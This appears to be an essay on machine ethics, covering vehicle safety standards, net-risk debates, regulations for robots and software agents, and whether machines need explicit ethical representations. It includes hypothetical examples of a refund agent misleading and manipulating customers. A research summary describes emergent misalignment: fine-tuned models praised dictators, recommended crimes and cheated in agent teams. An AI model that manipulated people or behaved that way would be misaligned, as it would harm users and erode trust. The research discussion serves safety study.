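Suppose a customer has a legal right to a refund for a faulty kettle, and the agent replies that the shop is happy to offer store credit. This is true, but it leads her to believe she can only get credit. The message goes to the right person, reveals nothing private and costs the shop nothing, so every limit described above allows it.

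A man writes to cancel his late wife's coffee subscription. The agent is allowed to offer discounts to customers who want to leave. It replies that she would have wanted him to keep the subscription, and again no check fails.

The agent can also harm people who never write to it. If the shop sells goods for small independent traders, its contract may let the shop recover refunds from them. An agent that approves every doubtful claim under £50 then keeps customers happy with lawful refunds that stay within its cap, but the traders pay for them.

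The designers of these systems acknowledge such gaps. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every action their policies allow is what the user wanted. Costa and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if it only altered the text of a message without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), 78% of the attacks that got past the permission checks used the same type of action as the legitimate task, so the checks could not be used to distinguish the attacks from the task. Kolluri and colleagues say that tracking data can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not against a model's own misunderstandings.

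More limits would help with all three examples. The shop could require fixed wording whenever a reply concerns refund rights, forbid discount offers in any conversation that mentions a death, and give traders a week to object before charging them. None of these rules contains an ethical term. The rule about deaths is the least dependable, because the agent would have to recognise that a customer who writes "she won't be needing it any more" may be referring to a death.

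A designer also has to think of each rule, and a message can mislead or hurt in more ways than anyone can list. The shop could avoid most of this problem by letting the agent send only replies that staff have written in advance and pass everything else to a clerk. Customers with ordinary questions would hardly notice, but the clerk would again have to do much of the work.

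## Where do standards and laws place the moral judgments that safety involves?

Constraints still require people to make moral choices, such as how large a gap a car must keep and how to divide the remaining risk between a cyclist and the people in oncoming cars. Standards and laws settle some of these choices, leave many to manufacturers, and leave very few to the machine.

### The moral judgment in the definition

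ISO 26262, an international standard on dangerous malfunctions in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen quote its definition of unreasonable risk, which is risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can measure how often a braking system fails, say once in every 100 million hours of driving, but no measurement will settle whether that rate is acceptable. The definition leaves open whose moral concepts are valid and how a manufacturer should find out.

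In practice, manufacturers assess hazards one at a time and reduce each risk until it is no longer unreasonable by itself. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add the risks together, so a car could pass with hundreds of small risks that add up to a large one. Manufacturers also rate each hazard partly by how well a driver could control the situation, which is hard to apply to a car without a driver.

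The standard covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers intended. Tesla once had to recall a driving system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The system did what its designers intended, so this was not a malfunction under the standard.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills part of this gap by covering hazards caused by an incomplete specification or inadequate technology, such as when a parked van hides a child from the car's sensors. It keeps ISO 26262's definitions of risk and safety, so it relies on society's moral concepts in the same way.

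UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman originated, lets whoever writes the safety case decide what "safe" means. Under the standard, a vehicle is safe if its overall risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". If the developer writes the safety case, the developer both sets the acceptable level of risk and argues that the vehicle meets it. UL 4600 does include long lists of matters for the developer to consider. It also counts harm to animals, property and the environment, so running over a dog is a loss under UL 4600 but not under ISO 26262.

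| | What safety requires | Losses that count | Who judges what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No unreasonable risk from malfunctions | Injury to people | Society, as the manufacturer interprets it |
| ISO 21448 | No unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification or limits of the technology | Injury to people | Society, as the manufacturer interprets it |
| UL 4600 | An acceptable overall risk | Harm to people, animals, property or the environment | The author of the safety case |
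| Koopman and Widen's proposal | Every safety constraint met | The same, plus wider harm to society, such as blocked fire engines | The people whom losses might affect |

### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrians killed

The simplest way to define "unreasonable" is to count deaths. Under this test, which engineers call a positive risk balance, a driverless car is safe enough if it kills fewer people in total than human drivers would. The test ignores who is killed, so a system could pass it by halving road deaths while killing twice as many pedestrians, as in Koopman and Widen's example. Suppose a region has 1,000 road deaths a year and can choose between two driving systems. The second brakes more readily for pedestrians than the first, so other vehicles run into it more often.

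| Deaths per year | Vehicle occupants | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| First system | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Second system | 350 | 190 | 540 |

The first system results in 40 fewer deaths a year than the second, but a rule that no group may become less safe would exclude it and leave only the second.

Whether the first system is good for a person depends on how they travel. If the region has ten million people, the yearly risk of death for someone who rides and walks an average amount falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. For someone who walks just as much but never rides in a car, the risk rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 25,000. That person gets none of the benefit and did not choose the risk. Many of these people would be children or people who cannot afford a car.

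The example is fairly easy because a better system is available. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a harder one from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which a vehicle kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting that vehicle would result in 900 more deaths overall. Goodall thought that people might still find it unacceptable, but he was predicting public opinion, and the public could be wrong.

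### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen would count a vehicle as acceptably safe only if it met all of a set of constraints. It would have to be at least as safe overall as a human driver, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, avoid driving that would be negligent in a person, and have no specific dangerous behaviour of the kind that leads to a recall. Other constraints cover industry standards, ethics and fairness. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman said a company should meet all the constraints before optimising for something else, such as further safety or profit.

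Koopman and Widen's argument about negligence draws on how courts treat people. A driver with a perfect record over 40 years is still guilty if they run a red light while drunk and hit someone. The court considers what the driver did in that incident, and the good record affects only the penalty. Koopman and Widen think a computer driver should get no more credit for its average safety record than a person would. They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes all the remaining ones by rolling through stop signs, and they doubt that the public would accept it.

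They also show that a company's cars can have a good overall safety record even if the computer drives badly. Suppose a company's driverless cars have 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer may be a worse driver than a person in the same car. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, even though the cars' overall record looked much better than the national average.

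The case for judging by net risk, meaning the total expected harm, is still strong. This approach gives every death the same weight and counts the deaths caused by delay. If engineers needed a year to fix the first system's problem with pedestrians, keeping it off the roads for that year would lead to 500 more deaths overall. In a 2017 report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued along these lines for allowing driverless cars once they were even slightly safer than human drivers. Someone who did not know whether they would be a passenger or a pedestrian would also have good reason to choose the first system.

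Constraints about groups raise a further difficulty, because somebody has to choose the groups. Koopman and Widen mention children, older people, cyclists, road workers, people with darker skin and several others. With enough groups, almost any new technology will make at least one slightly less safe, and a strict rule would forbid it.

The rule is also hard to check for small groups. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. A fleet would have to drive roughly 220 million miles without a death before a regulator could be 95% confident that it was no worse than that. If pedestrians made up a fifth of deaths, as in the example, the same check for pedestrians alone would take about 1.1 billion miles. Death figures will come too late to protect pedestrians from the start, so regulators who want to do that have to constrain the car's behavior near them,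 including its speed and the gap it leaves.

The two positions overlap. Koopman and Widen accept net risk as one constraint among several, and someone who cares mainly about net risk could accept a ban on large transfers of risk to people who gain nothing. A regulator could also keep part of the benefit by allowing the first system only on motorways while engineers fixed it. Treating safety as a set of constraints still requires moral judgment, because people have to choose the constraints. Koopman and Widen leave open what happens when the people affected disagree.

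### Road rules in Germany, the EU and the UN

In 2017 a German government commission produced one of the first sets of ethical rules for automated driving. According to Koopman and Widen, the second rule makes licensing automated cars justifiable only if they promise less harm than human drivers, and the third accepts the remaining risks if they achieve that. The first imaginary system would satisfy both rules, although the commission also wanted to minimise risk to vulnerable road users. The ninth rule prohibits offsetting one person's life against another's in an unavoidable crash, and sacrificing bystanders for the people in the car. The commission did not fully settle whether such offsetting is acceptable, because it conceded that reducing the number of innocent people hurt might sometimes be justifiable.

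Koopman and Widen suggest a simple way to apply the ninth rule. Once the software judges that the car will probably hurt somebody, the car may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but it may not take a path that endangers anyone new. A car about to hit a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. Mobileye's rule on swerving has much the same effect.

The EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users together, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. The first system would pass this net-risk definition in its 2022 form because 500 deaths are fewer than 1,000, though other parts of the approval process might still stop it. The EU has since amended the regulation, most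 recently in March 2026.

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. One is a global technical regulation, and each country, including the United States, decides whether to adopt it into its own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027, six months after 30 July 2026, unless more than a fifth of the member countries object.

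Both texts rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a session report that contrasts this approach with strict pass-or-fail tests. The general standard is that a vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they interpret that standard, and no method is preferred. The manufacturer therefore makes much of the moral judgment when it writes its safety case, which a public authority reviews.

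The draft's requirements for the machine itself concern physical outcomes. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, quotes requirements that the system's driving must not cause a collision and that, when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The second requirement is clear enough when the only choice is how hard to brake. But if braking in the lane would probably break one person's leg and swerving would slightly bruise three others, it does not specify which outcome is less severe. The manufacturer has to decide, and the car can then apply that decision as a formula.

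### The careful and competent driver

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to publish safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles and sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver, which is higher than the human average. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for a machine that never gets tired. Industry replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and the department agreed. The department also expects that a stricter standard would delay vehicles that might save lives, which is the net-risk argument again.

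The department decided that assessors will consider a vehicle's behaviour, including whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather, rather than a numerical target such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures arrive only after the government has authorised a vehicle. People in six public workshops also tended to describe careful driving in terms of behaviour. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, with a reference driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

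Under the draft, vehicles should improve road safety for everyone while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so both net risk and how it is shared matter. Doubling pedestrian deaths would surely count as disproportionate. It is less clear whether a rise in pedestrian deaths from 200 to 205 would count if total deaths halved. The department's commentary appears stricter than the principle, since it rules out any overall improvement that comes at the expense of a group's safety. Whoever applies the final text will have to decide how much of an increase in a group's risk, if any, is tolerable.

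Some of the principles use moral language, such as one that asks vehicles to be "considerate around pedestrians" and other people at greater risk. An assessor can check this by measuring how much room the car leaves and how early it slows down, and the car could pass without any concept of consideration. The draft makes the regulated company responsible for complying with the principles. The public consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the full legal framework.

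### Robots outside the road system

ISO 13482 is a safety standard for personal care robots, such as machines that help people move about at home. In *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) treat the requirement that such robots be safe as an ethical principle stated openly in the standard. They argue that ethical principles generally lead to standards, and standards to regulation. Most standards are voluntary until a regulator or a large customer requires them.

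BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution published in 2016 and revised in 2023, covers more than physical injury. It helps designers identify "ethical hazards", including deception, loss of privacy, addiction and loss of employment, and then reduce the risks as they would the physical risks from a moving arm. For example, designers of a talking robot for people who live alone might notice that a resident could come to believe the robot loves them, and decide that it should never claim to have feelings. The designers would be using an ethical category, deception, but the robot would only have to avoid certain statements. BS 8611 is guidance, so it is binding only if a contract or another rule requires it.

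The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, is binding and covers many robots. Some of its requirements concern machines that learn or act with varying autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. Engineers already use constraints of this kind, and the duty to meet them falls mainly on manufacturers.

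### Arguing that a system is ethically acceptable

A manufacturer could meet every physical requirement and still build a system that treats people unfairly. In 2023, Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed that developers write an ethics assurance case, which extends the safety case to cover ethical acceptability as a whole. The developer uses evidence to argue that using the system in a particular place does enough good, avoids unjustified harm, respects people's control over their own lives and distributes benefits and risks fairly. Transparency supports these claims because nobody can check an argument about a system whose workings are hidden. Porter and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre.

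The developer of the first imaginary driving system could argue convincingly that it does good, since it prevents 500 deaths a year. The claim about fairness would be much harder to defend, because pedestrians bear extra risk for the benefit of passengers. Writing the case would force the company to state this trade-off openly, and a regulator or a pedestrians' group could then challenge it. However, the method does not determine the answer, and a company that wanted to launch could write a one-sided case.

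An earlier paper, UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019), which Porter also co-wrote, recommends that designers test general principles against their judgments about particular situations and revise both until they agree. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. The paper adds that, in at least one author's experience, design reviews rarely leave enough time for this. That is a practical weakness of any scheme that relies on designers' moral reflection, and regulators could partly correct it by refusing to accept a case without a record of the discussion.

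Some judgments belong with a city rather than with the designer or the machine. Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis might draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are far safer than cars. Road deaths could then rise even if every robotaxi drove better than a person. As with the robotaxi incidents around the Tenderloin, no single car could correct this, but a city could limit the number of robotaxis or lower bus fares.

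### Rules for software agents

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its main duties concern AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The AI Act's preamble also mentions ethical principles such as fairness and human dignity, but these are non-binding and meant for the people who design and use AI.

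The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, but customers would still have to be told that they were dealing with a machine, unless that was obvious. The Act also bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. The message telling a widower that his late wife would have wanted him to keep the coffee subscription was manipulative, but the cost of some unwanted coffee would hardly count as significant harm, so the shop's managers would have to forbid such messages themselves.

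Governments have also begun to publish guidance specifically on agents. In January 2026 Singapore released a voluntary framework that asks organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before deploying it, make named people accountable for it and decide which actions need human approval. The access limits and approvals are similar to the refund agent's permissions, caps and approval prompts. The framework leaves the organisation to decide which harms are serious enough to require human approval, much as the UN rules leave manufacturers to interpret careful driving.

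### Whether any rule requires ethical reasoning in the machine

None of these standards and laws clearly requires a machine to reason about ethics. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving comes closest. If a crash is unavoidable, the vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give the protection of human life the highest priority, and it must not weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The first requirement puts a moral ranking into the car's behaviour. Engineers could meet it by giving a collision with a person a much higher penalty than a collision with a dog or a fence, without programming in a principle about the value of life. They could meet the second by not giving the planner information about age or sex.

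One reason for this pattern is that regulators can fine a company or withdraw its permit, whereas punishing a car would achieve nothing. In *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) likewise treat responsible robotics as a matter of human responsibility. The UK-RAS Network's paper, however, leaves open whether robots should ever be "moral machines" to which people delegate responsibility for some decisions.

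The lack of a requirement is only weak evidence that machines do not need ethics. Legislators tend to require what an inspector can check, and a braking distance is easier to check than a moral argument. The draft UN rules do not mandate any particular technology, so a manufacturer could submit a car whose planner explicitly compares how fairly different routes distribute risk. The manufacturer would have to show in its safety case that the comparison works, and the public authority would have to judge whether the planner's definition of fairness was acceptable.

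## What counts as an explicit representation of an ethical principle?

A planner that compares routes by fairness represents ethics explicitly. One with a large penalty for hitting people is harder to classify, because the penalty reflects somebody's moral judgment but is only a number. People disagree about whether machines need explicit ethics partly because they classify such cases differently.

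### Moor's four classes

The philosopher James Moor proposed an influential classification of ethical agents in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). He uses the term broadly enough to include a wristwatch.

| Class | What puts a machine in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not | A digital watch that helps its owner arrive on time |
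| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in ethical considerations, usually safety or security | Cash machines, autopilots |
| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information in varied situations and resolves conflicts between principles | Asimov's fictional robots |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | Normal adult humans |

A cash machine has to pay out the right amount, and it often limits how much a customer can withdraw in a day. The limit protects people whose cards are stolen, but nothing in the machine represents theft. By contrast, an explicit ethical agent acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", as Moor wrote in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Moor leaves open whether a machine would gain this ability through a written script, neural network training or simulated evolution.

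Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use two scales instead, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Yale Scientific illustrates them with a hammer, which has neither, and a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace by itself. A child safety lock has a little ethical sensitivity, because its designers had children's safety in mind, but no autonomy. Wallach and Allen call this operational morality, meaning the designers worked out the acceptable responses in advance. A machine has functional morality if it can assess and respond to moral challenges itself.

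Moor classifies an autopilot as an implicit ethical agent, but Wallach and Allen count it as an example of "functional morality" because it is so autonomous, even though it has little ethical sensitivity. Their label therefore does not imply that a machine represents any ethical principle.

### Four places for a principle

Suppose a company doesn't want its delivery robot to endanger people in order to go faster. It could put that principle in any of four places.

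| Place | What it might look like | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' requirements | A document says that speed must not come before safety, so the engineers cap the robot at walking pace | Revise the document and redesign the robot |
| A symbolic rule in the program | "If an action endangers a person, it is forbidden" | Edit the rule |
| A numerical weight in an objective | A route's cost rises steeply with the chance of hitting someone | Edit the number |
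| Text or learned features in a neural network | Written instructions to a language model, or patterns the network acquired in training | Rewrite the text, retrain the network or alter its internal activity |

In the first case, the machine contains only a speed limit, not the principle. In the other three, it contains something else, which may not be an ethical principle.

### A test with two parts

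A machine can reasonably be said to represent an ethical principle explicitly if it uses an ethical category when choosing what to do, and changing that category would change its behaviour across many situations. The first condition excludes a program that contains the word "fairness" only in a comment the program never uses, and the second excludes a response to a single situation, however good the moral reason for it.

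A category counts as ethical here if its members belong together because of moral considerations. Deception, for example, covers a fake review, a false price and the refund agent's true but misleading message about store credit. These share no wording, amount or recipient, so a program could not identify them all by checking such details.

This test requires some knowledge of how the machine works. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) argue in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* that this makes the test useless to regulators, because modern systems are too complex and opaque to inspect. They would judge a machine from outside, using two conditions. First, a theory of which actions are ethical must predict the machine's choices better than any other known theory. Second, it must be impossible for anyone to guarantee that the machine will always choose an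 ethical action.

One of their examples is a robotic floor cleaner that might push a toddler down the stairs. If engineers could prove that it never would, the robot would count as only an implicit agent. This makes some sense for legal liability, one of their main concerns, since a broken guarantee suggests a defective product. But it is an odd way to decide what is inside a machine, because a new proof could turn an explicit agent into an implicit one without any change to the robot.

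Their worry about opacity is still reasonable. It is less serious for the breadth requirement, because engineers can sometimes change a number, a rule or an instruction and see what the machine does, even if they cannot follow every step in between.

### Applying the test

**A lift door sensor** fails both parts of the test. When something breaks a beam of light across the doorway, the doors reopen. The designers wanted to avoid crushing people, but the controller represents only whether the beam is broken, and changing how it responds would affect only the doors.

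**A planner with a higher cost for hitting pedestrians.** Suppose the delivery robot picks the route with the lowest value of

cost = minutes + 1,000,000 × P(hit a pedestrian) + 1,000 × P(scrape a car)

where P is the probability of each event on that route. The pavement takes 10 minutes, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. A back lane takes 12 minutes, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of scraping a parked car. The pavement costs 10 + 10 = 20 and the lane costs 12 + 0.1 = 12.1, so the robot takes the lane. If an engineer cut the pedestrian weight to 100,000, the pavement would cost only 11 and the robot would take it.

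Changing the weight would alter routes all over the city, so the planner has the required breadth. But "pedestrian" is a physical category that the robot recognises by shape and movement. The planner assigns no penalty to blocking a wheelchair user's way, because nobody wrote a term for it. The planner is best classed as implicit, though a version that estimated many kinds of harm would be explicit.

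Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also class a machine that maximises a given table of values as implicit. They compare it to a calculator, which could be said to maximise the value of correct arithmetic. But the roboticist Alan Winfield calls one of his robots explicit in Moor's sense in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015). The robot simulates the consequences of its possible actions and chooses between them using fixed rules for minimising harm. Winfield accepts that it cannot justify its choices and calls it an "ethical zombie". Whether the robot passes the test depends on how many kinds of harm its rules cover.

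Whether a rule base containing the word "obligatory" explicitly represents an ethical principle depends on how the rest of the program uses the word. The word itself is little evidence, since a programmer could replace it with "flag 7" everywhere without changing the robot's behavior. If it appears only in a rule about calling an ambulance when someone is lying on the floor, the robot has a response to one emergency. But suppose forty rules identify obligations, including keeping promises and protecting guests' privacy, and another rule makes every obligation outrank the owner's orders. This rule base does represent a principle explicitly, because the program uses a general category of duty, and reversing the priority rule would change what the robot does in all forty kinds of situation.

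A language model can be trained on a written constitution, a document of principles for its conduct. After training, the model does not have to consult the document, whose effects are spread across billions of numbers in the network. The model may recite a principle without using it. In Vaid's experiments on teams of agents, for example, most agents cheated after seeing a cheat accepted, despite clear instructions. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the document alone whether the model explicitly represents a principle. They have to find out which categories the network has learned and what happens when they change those categories.

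### Moral categories that nobody programmed

Some general moral categories seem to form before a company trains a model to behave well. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 openly available models, half of them "base" versions that had not yet been trained as assistants. They looked for five categories from a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each, they gave a model short moral scenarios and recorded the activity inside the network as a list of numbers. They then calculated

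v = average activity for care scenarios − average activity for other scenarios

and did the same for the other four categories. The resulting patterns also helped to distinguish Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral category, including in the base models. Adding a multiple of v to a model's activity while it ran, which researchers call steering, shifted its moral judgments in predictable ways. This is good evidence that the networks use the categories in their answers, though answering a question about fairness is different from treating a customer fairly.

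In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that training language models on a narrow task can have broader effects. They fine-tuned models, meaning that they trained them further, on a small specialised set of 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a model trained this way began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

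Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found similar effects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* when they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked the model for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers broke the network's activity into simpler patterns, called features, and examined about 2.1 million of them. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responded most strongly to text quoting morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Nobody had programmed this feature, and changing it affected answers on many unrelated subjects.

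*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by eroding a model's existing safety training. This cannot be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues produced a similar degree of misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Nadaf tested whether the relevant activity patterns exist before fine-tuning. He ran the same responses through an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activity reflected only the description of the speaker. These differences largely overlapped across four unrelated subjects. Blocking the shared patterns during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random patterns had no effect. Adding the shared patterns to the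 original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Blocking the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. In Nadaf's runs with code, the educational version led to at least as many misaligned answers as the plain insecure version, the opposite of what Betley and colleagues found. The experiments also used only one fairly small model.

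It is also unclear how moral these categories are. Several of the features that Wang and colleagues found to control misalignment concern sarcasm or satire. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classified the features that changed most during fine-tuning and found that most had no apparent connection with alignment. Many concerned the structure of a conversation, although features for refusing requests and using empathetic language did weaken. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a finding that training on outdated bird classifications, which have no moral content, can also shift a model's apparent identity. The network may be representing what kind of character is speaking, including whether its morals are good or bad.

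These results suggest that networks contain general moral categories that nobody programmed, and that some of these categories pass both parts of the test, at least for answers to questions. They don't show that a constitution's principles are among them. To find out, a developer could train two otherwise identical models on constitutions that differ in one principle, such as honesty, and compare their choices over refunds, code and medical advice. The developer would also need to look for a feature that accounts for the difference. Whether written principles make agents safer is a separate question.

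### Principles or good judgment

A machine might also behave well without following any principle. In 2011, Allen wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* that machines capable of following moral principles were still a remote prospect. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy replied in an online discussion of the essay that this was the wrong goal. Dancy argued that people want a machine that responds to new situations as a wise or virtuous person would, and that requiring it to do so by following principles adds "a piece of optional theory".

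As a moral particularist, Dancy thinks that a consideration that favours an action in one case may not do so in another. His example was negligence. Looking away from a hot pan for a minute may be negligent if a toddler is in the kitchen and harmless otherwise. According to Dancy, no general criteria settle all such cases, but people who understand negligence can recognise it, which is why courts leave the question to juries. A machine would not need every part of a wise person's response, since it could choose correctly between two duties without regretting the one it failed to fulfil.

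Allen agreed with much of this. He thought ethical theories pointed to features worth considering, such as people's welfare, and doubted that any higher principle could settle every conflict between them. But he took Dancy to mean that nobody had any idea how to build a machine with subtle judgment. Dancy corrected him, saying he had meant that nobody knew how to build a machine that followed moral principles in the right way. He had even suggested that neural networks might learn from cases as children do, and that engineers could then copy the resulting skill from one machine to another.

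A machine like that could still pass the test. It could use negligence as a category without having a rule that defines it, and changing the category would affect many of its choices, though not always in the same direction. The findings about personas fit Dancy's picture fairly well, since something more like a character than a rule spread through those models. However, that character was a cartoonish villain, which is much easier to represent than a wise person.

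In his last reply, Allen said it remained an open question how far a more rule-bound system could get. He noted that the best programs for the board game Go then played like advanced amateurs, and thought imperfect methods might also produce something serviceable in ethics. Programs have since beaten the world's best Go players, mainly by learning from human games or from playing against themselves. This favours Dancy's suggestion about learning. But every game of Go has a clear winner, so a program can learn from whether it won. A reply to a grieving customer has no comparable result, so developers would have to rely on people's judgments of which replies were good.

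## Does greater autonomy make explicit ethics necessary?

No law clearly requires a machine to reason about ethics, but some machines might still need to in order to behave acceptably. The usual argument starts from the limits of foresight. Allen and colleagues noted that hundreds of engineers may each work on one part of a complex machine, so perhaps nobody fully grasps how the whole will respond to new inputs. They concluded that machines would need "ethical subroutines" to assess their own options. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, later set the argument out in more detail. It can be stated as four premises:

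1. Designers cannot foresee every situation that an autonomous machine will meet.
2. Some of the choices it faces in unforeseen situations are morally significant.
3. People cannot always avoid those choices by restricting where the machine works or by handing the decision to a human.
4. When they cannot, only a machine that represents moral considerations will choose acceptably.

If all four are true, some autonomous machines need explicit ethics to behave acceptably, but it doesn't follow that anyone should deploy them. Allen and colleagues wrote that if engineers could not build good enough moral agents, people should intervene more in machines' decisions. Scheutz mentions prohibiting autonomous robots but calls it unrealistic. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) recommends a version of that prohibition in its title.

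In the best-known critique, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Eight researchers replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), mostly in separate contributions, and they disagree with one another on several important points.

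### What designers can foresee

Few people dispute that designers fail to anticipate some hazards. Scheutz imagines a warehouse robot that stops suddenly because a worker has come close. The worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it, so the robot's safety feature causes the injury.

But a designer can use broad precautions to provide for situations without foreseeing them. For example, a rule against moving after a collision would have covered the situation in the Cruise crash. The argument for explicit ethics depends on situations that no such precaution covers, and nobody seems to have counted them.

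Limited foresight is also a problem for machine ethics. Allen and colleagues warn that if engineers treat ethics as a set of constraints, the machine will behave inoffensively only in situations its designers predicted. A machine that learns morality from examples may draw the wrong lesson from them. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) think implicit ethics is clearly better where it is possible, because people can evaluate the machine's moral choices while they are building it. They consider explicit moral agency the only option where the setting is too unpredictable or complex. Engineers would then rely on machine ethics where they were least able to test it.

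### A morally charged setting and a moral role

Scheutz argues that any ordinary decision can become morally charged because acting or failing to act might harm someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a kettle can also harm someone, as can a phone that leaks personal data. If the potential for harm were enough to require moral reasoning, nearly every device would need it.

They distinguish being in a morally charged setting from being given a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home has to be gentle and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their main example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for patterns in breathing and speech that suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on these calls, but Corti only advises the human operator, who decides what to do.

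Fabio Fossa objects that Corti is a poor test because it isn't autonomous. He proposes instead that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, automating the whole task gives the machine a moral role. By this criterion, a fully automated emergency line would have a moral role. Alejandro Rosas, replying in the same paper, disagrees. He argues that once Corti could detect heart attacks as reliably as a cash machine counts money, it could send the ambulance itself without any moral reasoning, because the task is narrow and few moral rules apply.

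Rosas seems to be right about ordinary calls. If two people call and only one ambulance is free, software could rank the calls by urgency using a protocol that doctors wrote. A call would be harder to rank if the caller said that her collapsed husband had always refused hospital treatment, but the service could pass that call to a person. Fossa's criterion for moral roles is therefore too broad. A task may require moral agency when a human does it partly because nobody has yet settled the difficult parts in advance.

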